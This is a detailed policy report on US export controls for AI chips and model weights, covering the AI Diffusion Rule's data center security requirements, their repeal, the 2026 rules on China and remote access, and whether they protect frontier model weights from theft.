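- the physical security of each site, and the rules on which employees could enter it or log in
- a security plan that covered monitoring, staff and the reporting of incidents, and stated how much computing power each use required
- the design of the network and the companies that supplied it

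An inspector could compare the figures for computing power with the chips in use. If an operator had said that its customers needed 500 chips for weather forecasting, but the inspector found 5,000 running, the operator would have to explain the difference.

To complete the process, a company needed its national government to assure the Commerce and State departments that the technology would be safe and secure in its country. The reviewers also considered whether that government had its own export controls and followed international agreements on them.

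An approved operator had to report to BIS every six months on which chips it had, how it was using them, and who its customers were. It could not pass the chips on to another company without separate permission.

BIS said it would fit security conditions to the risks of each case, and it did not publish a minimum standard. This approach let BIS require more of operators in riskier countries. But operators could not know in advance how much security would be enough, and outsiders could not tell whether two approved operators had met the same standard.

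### More chips for operators that accept security rules

The AI Diffusion Rule extended the license requirement to the whole world and sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies and partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, faced almost no limits. The countries in Group D:5, along with Macau, remained cut off. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen, formed a middle group.

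A company in the middle group could get chips in three main ways. The limits in the table come from BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Dividing them by 15,832, the TPP of one H100, gives the equivalent number of H100s.

| Route | Limit in TPP | Limit in H100s | Security BIS required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small purchases without a license | 26.9 million a year for each company | About 1,700 | A signed statement, but no security standard |
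| Ordinary licenses | 790 million for the whole country through 2027 | About 50,000 | No published list |
| Approval as a national operator | 5,064 million for each company in each country by 2027 | About 320,000 | Supplement No. 10, a list of 19 requirements |

A single approved operator could therefore install more than six times as many chips as all the companies in the country that relied on ordinary licenses combined. Its chips did not count toward the country's limit, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The law firm Covington noted that several national operators could work in the same country, each with its own limit. Together, five of them could have installed the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s by 2027.

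A government could also as much as double its country's limit, to about 100,000 H100s, by promising to protect the chips. Once a country reached its limit, BIS would refuse further license applications. Anyone who wanted to build a very large data center in a middle-group country therefore had a strong reason to seek approval and accept the security rules.

The limit for national operators rose every quarter, from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 100,000 at the end of that year and 270,000 at the end of 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS set these limits one generation behind what it thought the most advanced models would need. For a rough comparison, the H100s and H200s in the Colossus fleet came to more than 3 billion TPP in June 2025, a level the limit would have reached in the third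 quarter of 2026.

The limits would have allowed fewer of the newer, more powerful chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* calculated that a country's limit of 50,000 H100s would equal about 13,200 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Both amounts provide the same computing power by BIS's measure, so the limit would become tighter only relative to US facilities, which kept growing.

The route for small purchases left a security gap because a company could fill about 212 eight-chip servers a year without showing anyone how it guarded them. One such server is enough to run a compressed copy of the trillion-weight model in the earlier example. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, added that a buyer could set up several shell companies and collect chips through each. They wanted to lower the limit initially to about 300 H100s.

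### Universal and national operators

BIS offered two kinds of Data Center VEU approval. *Universal* status was for companies based in the United States or the 18 favored countries. One approval let such a company build data centers anywhere outside Group D:5 and Macau. BIS aimed to decide on complete applications within 30 days and promised not to add conditions beyond those in Supplement No. 10. The company had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new site.

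*National* status was open to companies based anywhere outside Group D:5 and Macau, but each approval covered only one country. BIS could add conditions if the location was risky, and the operator had to provide a list of its customers. The supplement also required an arrangement between the two governments for operators from the middle group, though another part of the rule said only that BIS might seek assurances.

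A national operator also had to be able to prove that its chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring *ping time*, which is how long a machine takes to answer a signal from a secure server nearby. A signal in an optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than five milliseconds, the machine can't be more than 500 kilometers away.

If one company owned the chips and another ran them, both needed approval. This matters for the custody argument because the operator's employees may be able to access the weights even if another company owns the chips.

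Universal operators had no fixed limit in TPP. BIS instead limited the share of their AI computing power that they could put in certain places:

- no more than 25% outside the United States and the favored countries
- no more than 7% in any one country in the middle group
- for American companies, no more than 50% outside the United States

An American company that owned the equivalent of one million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 at home. It could put up to 250,000 in the middle group, with no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it would need at least four countries to use its full allowance. To expand further in the middle group, it would first have to build more at home or in a favored country.

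The caps were meant to keep the largest clusters in the United States and a few close allies, but they did not make any particular data center more secure. A well-guarded data center in Malaysia counted as much toward the 7% cap as a badly guarded one. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought the 7% cap would have added little to national security beyond the 25% cap and the security rules, and they wanted BIS to drop it.

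### Owners, suppliers and staff

Paragraphs 13 to 18 of Supplement No. 10 contain the security rules. They were the same for universal and national operators.

Paragraph 13 required the operator, its parent companies and its subsidiaries to be free of ownership, control or influence linked to Macau or a Group D:5 country. BIS borrowed the test from the manual for companies that handle American classified information. BIS reviewers would look at the operator's finances, its leaders' and owners' links to those governments, and any record of passing on technology without permission. An operator short of money is a risk because a foreign investor could rescue it in exchange for influence.

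The operator also could have no ties, including joint research, to military or military-intelligence organizations covered by US export rules. It had to report nearly all investments and loans from companies based in Group D:5 or Macau, and stop depending on those companies for advanced chips and advanced networking equipment. CSIS noted that many companies in the middle group had bought Chinese networking equipment because it was cheap, and that replacing it would be difficult and expensive.

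Paragraph 18 required an operator to have a plan for vetting everyone with access to the building or its computer systems, and to check anyone who would enter without an escort against US sanctions lists. The operator was supposed to reject anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of a Group D:5 country or Macau. People who had worked for private companies from those places needed extra vetting for continuing ties. The operator also had to run a program to detect insider threats, based on a guide from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

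Checking past employment is easy but identifies only some of the people who might steal weights. The automatic bans would miss a technician whom Chinese intelligence recruited after ten years at an American company, or a former officer of the host country's own intelligence service. The insider program might catch either of them, but BIS let the operator design most of it.

### Buildings and outside audits

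Paragraph 14 required data centers to meet the conditions of *FedRAMP High*. FedRAMP is the program through which the US government approves cloud services for its own use. High is its strictest level, for unclassified systems whose failure could do severe harm. The requirements come from NIST SP 800-53, the catalog of controls that the SL5 Task Force later used for its draft.

BIS added nine controls from the catalog, including 24-hour guards at the entrances, a staffed center that watches for attacks, and tests in which people try to get past the building's physical defenses. BIS also banned windows in the areas that hold the servers. The operator needed either a constant patrol or an alarm system around the perimeter, with guards who could respond within 15 minutes. Three more requirements came from the Defense Department's construction rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence.

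Operators had to give the highest rating for confidentiality, integrity and availability to both model weights and private techniques for training advanced models. Because integrity concerns tampering, the rating covered sabotage as well as theft.

An outside auditor had to confirm each year that the data center complied with the controls, and BIS could see the result. The auditor needed FedRAMP accreditation and experience certifying a cloud service at the High level. This is a stronger check than the self-certification in the SL5 draft.

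Under paragraph 14, operators also needed procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips". BIS didn't explain what these should be. A private company can't stop a government that sends soldiers to its data center, but it could prepare to erase the weights and the encryption keys before the soldiers reached the machines.

### The six-month test

Paragraph 15 has the rules written specifically for AI. Operators had to follow guidance from the National Security Agency and CISA, and keep logs of how people used the models. The strictest rules applied to the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models:

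1. The operator had to store the weights on machines that no other organization used.
2. It had to examine every *interface*, meaning every channel through which a person or program could reach the weights, and work out how much data the channel needed to send out. It then had to monitor the flow and block anything above that rate.
3. If the permitted rate would let the weights out in six months or less, the interface had to be narrow, so that it could do only a few defined things, such as answer a question.

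For the two-terabyte model in the earlier example, the threshold is about 127 kilobytes a second. An engineer's remote-access tool on a one-gigabit connection would far exceed that, so the operator would have to slow the connection down or replace the tool with something more limited. A chatbot service would be allowed to exceed the threshold because it accepts questions and returns only answers, but the operator would have to protect it against attempts to reconstruct the model from those answers.

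The test suits both a quiet training facility and a busy service, but it has three weaknesses. First, BIS applied it to each interface separately. If a data center had ten interfaces that would each take just over six months to leak the weights, an intruder who controlled all ten could leak them in about 18 days. Second, BIS did not say whether to count a compressed copy. Counting the four-bit version of the model would lower the dividing line to about 32 kilobytes a second. Third, BIS did not require operators to build the limits into hardware, so an intruder with enough access might be able to change them.

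### Chips in transit and at the end of their lives

Paragraph 16 required a security plan for each chip shipment. The operator had to use approved carriers, record who held the chips at every stage, protect them from theft and tampering, and count and inspect them on arrival. The operator had 30 days to report any loss to BIS. Paragraph 17 required the operator to erase and dispose of old chips in a way that others could verify.

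These two paragraphs mainly address diversion, since chips hold no model weights while they are being shipped. The inspections also protect weights indirectly, because an attacker who modifies a chip in transit could later use it to spy on the models it runs.

### Where the largest models could be trained and stored

Paragraphs 7 and 8 restricted what an approved operator could do with its chips. They applied only to models under the rule's new control on weights, whose threshold was 10^26 training operations.

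Under paragraph 7, an operator needed BIS's permission to train such a model, or part of one, outside the United States and the favored countries. It also needed permission to rent chips for that purpose to a company based outside them. It could adjust a finished model without permission if this took no more than 25% of the operations used in the original training. Customers could also use finished models, or rent chips to run them.

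The chip limits would not have prevented this training on their own. At 40% of their full 16-bit speed, 50,000 H100s working together would reach 10^26 operations in about two months. A national operator's 320,000 would take nine days. The rule on training therefore did more than the chip limits to keep the largest training runs out of the middle group, and BIS would have needed reports and inspections to enforce that rule.

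Under paragraph 8, an operator could store the controlled weights in the United States or a favored country. It could also store them in a middle-group country, but only at a site owned or run by a company from the United States or a favored country. Any site in a middle-group country also had to follow paragraphs 14, 15 and 18.

An Emirati company that had passed every audit could therefore buy hundreds of thousands of chips but could not keep the weights of an advanced American model at a site it owned and ran in Abu Dhabi. An American cloud company could keep them at a site next door with the same protections. For the most valuable weights, BIS relied on where a company was based as well as on its security, probably because the host government would have less power over a foreign company than over one of its own.

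A license exception let companies from favored countries store controlled weights in the middle group of countries. BIS applied the same three security paragraphs to companies that used it, even if they had no Data Center VEU approval. So even a small data center that never sought approval would have needed strong security before such a company could legally store controlled weights there.

### Which security level does the list match?

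BIS did not connect its requirements to RAND's security levels, but a rough comparison is possible.

| Subject | Supplement No. 10 | RAND's SL3 | RAND's SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | A vetting plan, bans based on past employers, an insider-threat program | Background checks for all employees, approval by two people | Screening like that for people who handle nuclear weapons |
| Copies of the weights | No limit on the number | A few, under central management | A few, under central management |
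| Machines | Not shared with other organizations | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them | Physically separate machines, confidential computing |
| Outgoing data | A narrow interface if the weights could leave within six months | 400 kilobytes an hour for researchers' interface | 5% of the weights a year, enforced in hardware |
| Building | Guards around the clock, no windows near the servers | Two locked doors or checkpoints, a search for intruders every hour | Two employees together can't enter without someone else's approval |

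The list roughly matches SL3. Its requirements for dedicated machines and buildings go some way toward SL4. Its rules on copies and outgoing data are weaker than SL3, and the list itself doesn't require two-person approval or confidential computing. Someone who gave those omissions more weight could reasonably rate it nearer SL2.

The ownership and staff rules show that BIS was most worried about China and other embargoed states, but SL3 is not meant to stop even routine operations by the most capable states. The listed requirements would have made theft by a state harder but not reliably prevented it. They were still demanding for 2025, when the SL5 Task Force's co-leader thought most frontier developers were only finishing SL2.

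BIS also gave operators until January 15, 2026 to meet the audit, network and staff requirements in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18. Companies had to follow most of the rule from May 15, 2025, so an approved operator could have received chips for eight months before it had to meet those requirements. BIS could later revoke its approval, but the operator would already have had the chips.

### Objections from industry and allies

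Morrison Foerster reports that executives in the chip and AI industries thought the rule would hold back development. According to CSIS, Oracle, an American cloud company, planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have taken it over the 7% cap. Most large operators had less to fear, since more than half of the world's AI data center capacity was already in the United States, and more than three-quarters was in either the United States or the favored countries.

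CSIS expected Malaysia to lose the most. Forecasts showed its data center capacity growing from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, was expected to rent 628 megawatts of that, about 18%. Malaysia was therefore both an important market for American companies and a place where Chinese companies could get computing power that BIS did not want them to have.

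The security rules also favored some companies over others. CSIS pointed out that large cloud companies from the United States and its close allies already had similar controls, while operators in the middle group would often have to build them from nothing. *The Closing Window to Win*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued that the program would be beneficial because it would keep American and allied companies the preferred builders of data centers and give companies in other countries a reason to separate from Chinese suppliers.

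Allies objected to their place in the rankings. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the favored countries, and EU officials feared that the rule would limit access to chips. Poland and the Baltic states were in the middle group despite their strong support for American security policy. CSIS suspected that BIS favored countries whose export controls worked much like its own. Differences in export controls could be a good reason to worry about smuggling from Poland, but they are weak evidence of whether a particular data center in Warsaw could protect a model.

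CSIS also warned that, over time, countries in the middle group might work together on less advanced AI technology to depend less on Washington. They might also turn to open-weight models, because the controls did not apply to published weights. Publishing a model would exempt it from the storage rules, but would also give everyone the weights those rules were meant to protect. CSIS thought China could gain the most from such a shift because it was the leading contributor to open models.

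Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy accepted several of these criticisms. They wanted to move the whole EU, Israel, Switzerland and Iceland into the favored group, tell other countries how to join it, and give India a higher limit. But they defended the basic design. Most data centers have far fewer than 50,000 advanced chips, so the country limit left room for a lot of ordinary business.

They also thought the alternatives were worse. If BIS restricted only the countries where smuggling had already appeared, smugglers would move to others. If it restricted America's closest allies too, they might stop helping to keep chipmaking equipment from China. Dropping the controls outside the embargoed countries would encourage companies to build a strategic industry in places that didn't share American interests. Negotiating a separate deal with each country would take more staff than the government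 had. The Biden administration had needed months to help arrange one deal between Microsoft and G42, an Emirati technology company.

Most of the dispute was about country groups and chip limits, not about guards, audits or the six-month test. BIS could have dropped the 7% cap, or moved Poland into the favored group, without changing the security requirements. It did need some limit on unapproved operators, because a company that can buy all the chips it wants without approval has no reason to accept inspections. But that limit did not have to be 50,000 chips, or the same for India as for a small country.

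### The decision not to enforce the rule

On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to apply, the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce it. BIS also said it would formally repeal the rule and issue a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. These reasons closely matched the complaints from industry and allies, and did not include a finding that the security measures were too weak or that foreign data centers were already safe.

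The January 2026 deadline for the audits, network protections and staff checks passed without enforcement, so BIS never learned how many operators could have met these requirements or how much they would have cost. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, still listed the requirements when it was checked on August 26, 2026.

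## Which chip export rules are in force, and do they still protect weights?

As of early December 2026, the US chip rules deal mainly with who will use the computing power. BIS has rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which contained its most detailed list of security requirements for data centers that hold valuable weights. BIS can still demand security measures from a buyer who needs a license, but buyers in many countries don't need one.

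| Where the chips are going | License needed? | What BIS looks at |
|---|---|---|
| China or Macau, for chips up to about the level of the H200 | Yes, with case-by-case review | The buyer's customers, its physical security, and who receives some of the models trained on the chips |
| Other sales to Country Group D:5 or Macau, and sales anywhere to companies with headquarters there | Yes, with a presumption of denial | Where the buyer and its ultimate parent company are based |
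| A data center that supplies more than 12 million TPP to such companies | Yes, with case-by-case review | Who the customers are and who owns them |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, except for US-headquartered companies | The risk of diversion |
| The Gulf states, Central Asia and some other countries | Yes | The buyer and its plans, including security if BIS asks |
| Most other countries | No | Nothing before shipment, unless the buyer or its customers fall under one of the rows above |

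### Chips for China under the January 2026 rule

Since January 15, 2026, BIS has been willing to consider exports to China of some chips that it would previously have refused. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too powerful to qualify.

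Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so to qualify, the chips have to pass through the United States, where an independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment to confirm the chips' performance. The presumption of denial still applies if a company ships the same chips to China directly from Taiwan, or if a Chinese company wants them for a data center in a third country.

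Several of the conditions protect American supply. The exporter must show that its sales to China won't delay orders from American customers, and China may receive no more than half the volume of a product that American customers have received. For every 100,000 H200s sold in the United States, 50,000 could therefore go to China. If an eight-chip server produces 1,000 tokens a second, as in the earlier example, those 50,000 chips could produce 540 billion tokens a day, enough for 54 million people to use 10,000 each.

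The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that the extra chips will help China develop better frontier models. The chips would also let a Chinese company make more use of a stolen model, so the January rule reduces the protection that a chip shortage provides.

The conditions that concern security, as the Bureau of Industry and Security set them out, are:

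- **Customer checks.** The buyer must describe how it will keep military users, weapons programs and blacklisted companies from using the chips remotely.
- **Remote users.** The exporter must list the customers who will rent the chips if they are from China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela.
- **Physical security.** The exporter must describe how the buyer protects the site. BIS did not publish a minimum standard.
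- **Weights.** If the buyer rents out its chips, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will pass on weights trained on them to users that the license doesn't disclose, unless BIS approves. Military users may not have remote access to models trained on the chips either.

The condition on weights is the closest thing to a weight-security rule still in force, but its purpose is the opposite of the custody argument's. It is meant to stop models trained in China from reaching the Chinese military or other users BIS hasn't approved. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so a Chinese data center would not normally have an American frontier model to protect.

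The condition also has large gaps. A developer that bought H200s for its own use, and rented none of them out, would not have to promise anything about who received its weights, though the ban on military uses would still apply. The condition also does not cover a stolen American model that someone runs on the chips, because the model's developer trained it elsewhere. But read literally, the condition would stop a Chinese developer from publishing an open-weight model trained on rented H200s without BIS's permission, since publication gives the weights to everyone. BIS did not say whether it intended this.

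BIS says it will routinely check exporters' statements by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. An inspector could count chips and look at locks if the Chinese authorities allowed a visit. It would be far harder to establish that nobody had copied a file from one Chinese company to another.

### Chinese-owned companies outside China

The January rule kept the headquarters test. Since November 17, 2023, that test has required a license to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies, even those in Singapore or Japan.

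In January 2025, BIS's AI Diffusion Rule moved the part of this requirement covering the most powerful chips into the section of the regulations that contained the new worldwide license requirement. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied.

On May 31, 2026, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the license requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule and still applied. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese companies might have used the apparent gap to buy Blackwell chips without licenses, and that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap. Until further notice, BIS let genuine data center operators that otherwise complied with the regulations keep using the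 chips they had.

The requirement serves the denial argument. BIS applies it based on where the parent company is located, so a Chinese-owned data center in Singapore faces a presumption of denial however good its security is. The requirement probably has little effect on American weights, because an American developer would be unlikely to put its best model in a Chinese company's data center.

BIS has suspended another ownership rule, which would extend its restrictions on certain blacklisted companies to their affiliates. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through January 10, 2027. The headquarters test still covers advanced chips for any affiliate whose ultimate parent is in China.

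### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center in Malaysia could therefore buy chips lawfully and rent them to a company in Beijing.

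BIS narrowed this gap with a new section of its regulations, § 744.24, which took effect on November 19, 2026. The section still regulates the movement of chips, but a company now needs a license to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from Group D:5 or Macau. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the rule by declining to ask. BIS expects sellers and operators to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

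Twelve million TPP, or about 758 H100s, equals only about 200 of Nvidia's GB300 chips by CSIS's conversion. That is too few to fill three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

#### An example of a data center that crosses the threshold

Suppose a Norwegian company owns 4,000 H100s in Oslo and rents 600 of them to a Chinese developer. The total size of the data center doesn't matter. The company is supplying the developer with:

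600 × 15,832 = 9,499,200 TPP

It doesn't need a license. Then the developer asks for 200 more chips:

800 × 15,832 = 12,665,600 TPP

That is over the threshold. The rule also covers later changes of use, so the Norwegian company must get a license before it rents out the additional 200 chips, even though it already owns them and bought them lawfully for other customers. BIS decides such applications case by case.

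The company might try to supply the 200 chips from a second site in Bergen. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power of *linked data centers*, meaning sites that share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. If Oslo and Bergen work this way, the total is still 800 chips, but if they are separate, each is below the threshold. A developer could also rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated operators, though it would struggle to train one large model across them.

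If the customer were instead a second Chinese company, a cautious operator would still add the two amounts together, because BIS describes the threshold in terms of computing power supplied to "companies" from the restricted countries.

If the Norwegian company had already been renting out all 800 chips before the rule appeared, it would have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Without one, it would face restrictions on future exports. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of such earlier arrangements "contestable". Operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice have a reasonable complaint if BIS now treats their old contracts as violations.

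The license requirement does not apply to *commercial recommender systems*, such as software that chooses the next video on a social network or suggests products in an online store. BIS says these don't pose the same threat to national security. If the Oslo customer used its chips only to recommend videos, it could rent all 4,000. The exception could matter a great deal to ByteDance, which was expected to rent a large share of Malaysia's data center capacity. But the same chips can train a language model, so the exception's reliability depends on how well the operator knows what its customer is running.

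#### Does the threshold protect weights?

The threshold makes sense for limiting large training runs, because 757 H100s running at 40% of their full 16-bit speed would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level from which the AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights applied.

It makes much less sense as a way to limit the use of stolen weights. A Chinese customer could rent 94 eight-chip servers at one data center without a license, and running the trillion-weight model in the earlier example takes only four. The operator would have no duty to notice whose model its customer was running.

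The Norwegian company's own security doesn't affect whether it needs a license under § 744.24. Suppose it runs an American closed-weight model on some of its other 3,200 chips. It would need a license to rent 800 chips to the Chinese developer however good its security was, but it wouldn't need one if it had no Chinese customers, even if it had no guards and let every technician log in to the servers. The rule may make the weights slightly safer if fewer Chinese companies rent machines beside American models, but the threshold still allows each data center to rent hundreds of machines to such companies.

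BIS could ask for better security when it reviews a § 744.24 application. But the review happens because the customer is Chinese, so BIS could do so only at data centers that choose to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said the Treasury Department and National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Its announcement did not mention model weights. Supporters in Congress also described the rule as a way to deny chips to China. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

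The rule is already binding, but BIS could still change it. Issuing it as an interim final rule let the Commerce Department skip much of the usual process (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

### Licenses for five more countries

The November rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose these countries because it saw a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. The commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the national security advisor. BIS also threatened to punish countries that tolerate evasion, through measures such as import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

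Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt in these five countries if the seller reports the transactions. An American cloud company can therefore put chips in Kuala Lumpur without a license, while a Malaysian company there needs one.

That distinction is reasonable if the aim is to prevent diversion. A large American company has a lot to lose from smuggling, and US prosecutors can reach its executives and its money. The exemption is harder to defend if the aim is to protect model weights, because local technicians can bribe a guard or copy a disk in an American-owned building too. American cloud companies are among the operators most likely to run American closed-weight models abroad, and in these five countries BIS gave up the chance to attach security conditions to their licenses.

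The AI Diffusion Rule would have applied its security requirements even to American companies' sites in Malaysia if those sites held the most advanced weights. The November rule requires only reports on the chip transactions.

BIS also made it harder for companies in restricted countries to have advanced chips made elsewhere. Chip factories must presume that certain advanced designs are for controlled data center chips, and BIS gave some designers fewer ways to show otherwise. This change affects the supply of chips but does not directly affect the security of weights.

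### What remains of the Data Center VEU program?

In November 2026 BIS formally rescinded the worldwide license requirement and "other regulatory changes" made by the AI Diffusion Rule. Its summary does not mention the Data Center VEU program, so the program's status depends on which of its parts came from that rule.

BIS created the program in a separate October 2024 rule, and the AI Diffusion Rule later added the security requirements in Supplement No. 10. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) therefore describes the 2025 version as an update to the program's authorizations.

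Rescinding the 2025 changes therefore most likely removed the list but left the 2024 program. This is not certain, because the law firm Morrison Foerster says BIS removed "most" of the AI Diffusion Rule. The firm says BIS kept an exception for companies that make chips and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. Neither sets security standards for data centers. BIS also removed the classification for model weights, ECCN 4E091.

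If this reading is right, an operator in Abu Dhabi can still apply for advance approval on the 2024 terms but can no longer look up the minimum requirements. BIS could use the old list as an internal guide, or accept much less.

The immediate loss of security is small because BIS never enforced the list. The larger loss is that companies no longer have an incentive to accept it. A company in Poland or India now needs no license unless it falls under one of the rules on Chinese ownership or customers, so it has no reason to volunteer for inspections by American officials.

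Whether an export needs a license now depends on both old and new country lists. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS restored the earlier requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include Vietnam, Central Asia and the Gulf states. The exemption for American companies in the five newly restricted countries doesn't extend to these groups. An American cloud company could therefore be asked about its security in Abu Dhabi but not in Kuala Lumpur or Warsaw, even if it ran the same model in all three.

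#### Security conditions on individual licenses

BIS can still attach security conditions to an ordinary license, as it has done for buyers in the Gulf. It might require an operator to screen its staff, keep chips used for American models separate from other customers' machines, or let inspectors in.

These conditions have much the same strengths and weaknesses as those of the 2024 program. BIS can fit them to each case and update them as attackers improve without rewriting the regulations. But license terms usually aren't public, and a buyer can't prepare for standards it hasn't seen. This is a serious problem for measures that operators have to build into the facility. Two buyers with the same risks might also receive different terms because one negotiated better or had more help from its government.

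A case-by-case system therefore protects weights only when the buyer needs a license, officials ask about weights, and somebody checks the answer. The current rules require some buyers to get a license, but largely leave the officials handling each case to decide whether to ask about weights and check the answer.

### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet. The House passed it on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that the bill would still need to pass the Senate and be signed by the president, and that its Senate sponsors and cosponsors include Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris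 Coons.

The act would still matter after the November rule, because § 744.24 applies only when someone exports chips or transfers them abroad. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Texas never leave the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology says the bill is meant to clarify that export controls can cover some foreign use of computing power located in the United States. The bill would also give BIS a firmer legal basis for regulating rentals than a rule that has to work around the agency's own earlier advice.

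The power would help protect weights mainly if BIS used it to learn who was running which models. It would not by itself require a data center to guard its other customers' models.

The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have security mechanisms that help sellers detect diversion, chiefly by verifying where the chips are. The chipmakers' trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026), objected in March that Congress should not require "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and that these might reduce trust in American products.

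A working location check could show that a chip had moved from Malaysia to China, but it would not detect a thief who copied the weights and left the chip in place. Protecting weights requires different features, such as the attestation and sealed-off computing areas described earlier.

Congress may also act through the annual defense bill, which often carries measures that would struggle to pass alone. As of December 3, lawmakers were considering stricter chip controls for this year's bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

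## Can model weights themselves be put under export control?

BIS has tried this once, in January 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule added an entry for the weights of advanced AI models, ECCN 4E091, to the control list. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) says the entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster reports.

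### What ECCN 4E091 covered

A company needed a license to send controlled weights to any other country. The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), set a presumption of denial for any recipient with headquarters outside the United States and the 18 favored countries. BIS treated weights more strictly than chips. An Indian company could expect approval for chips until India reached its limit, but a refusal if it asked for a copy of a frontier model.

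Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, called a *deemed export*. Many engineers at American AI developers are foreign citizens, so BIS exempted permanent, regular employees of companies from the United States and the favored countries. A contractor from India who came for a few months would still have needed a license to handle the weights.

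The license exception let companies from the favored countries send weights to sites abroad that met the rule's security requirements. Read literally, the exception required the same security in London as in Kuala Lumpur.

#### A threshold that rose with open-weight models

The threshold of 10^26 operations could rise, because BIS also exempted any closed-weight model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model on widely used benchmarks. Suppose that matching the best open-weight model takes 4 × 10^26 operations. A closed-weight model trained with 3 × 10^26 would then be exempt, and one trained with 5 × 10^26 would need a license. A developer could classify its own model or ask BIS to confirm that it was exempt.

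The exemption kept BIS from guarding secrets that were no longer worth much, but it compared models by the computing power used to train them rather than by their abilities, which are the source of the danger. A developer with a better training method could use 3 × 10^26 operations to make a model that beat every open-weight one, and that model would still be exempt if an open-weight model had used more. This would probably have happened often, given the estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability about every eight months.

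BIS did not require a license for published weights, reasoning that the benefits of letting developers publish them "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models", as quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Oddly, this meant that a developer needed a license, which it would probably not get, to give its weights to one hospital in India, but needed no permission to give them to the whole world, including the Chinese army.

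#### How the control on weights supported the control on chips

With chip controls alone, a company that couldn't buy chips could pay an American cloud company to train a model in Texas and then download the weights, without any chip crossing a border. Under 4E091, the download would have needed a license. BIS also warned cloud companies that if they trained a controlled model for a customer based outside the favored countries, they might be helping it break the law. They had to ask whether the customer planned to take the weights abroad.

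Chip controls also supported the control on weights, because BIS used the chips to claim authority over models made in other countries. The rule included a foreign direct product rule for weights, which put a controlled model under US law if someone trained it abroad on advanced chips that were themselves under US law, as nearly all advanced chips are.

Suppose a French developer had trained a model in Paris with 5 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips, and that this exceeded the threshold. The developer could have sent a copy to its own data center in Dubai without a license if the site met the security requirements. To give a copy to an Emirati company, it would have needed a US license and would probably have been refused one, even if no American had worked on the model. Compressing or retraining the model would not have removed the control.

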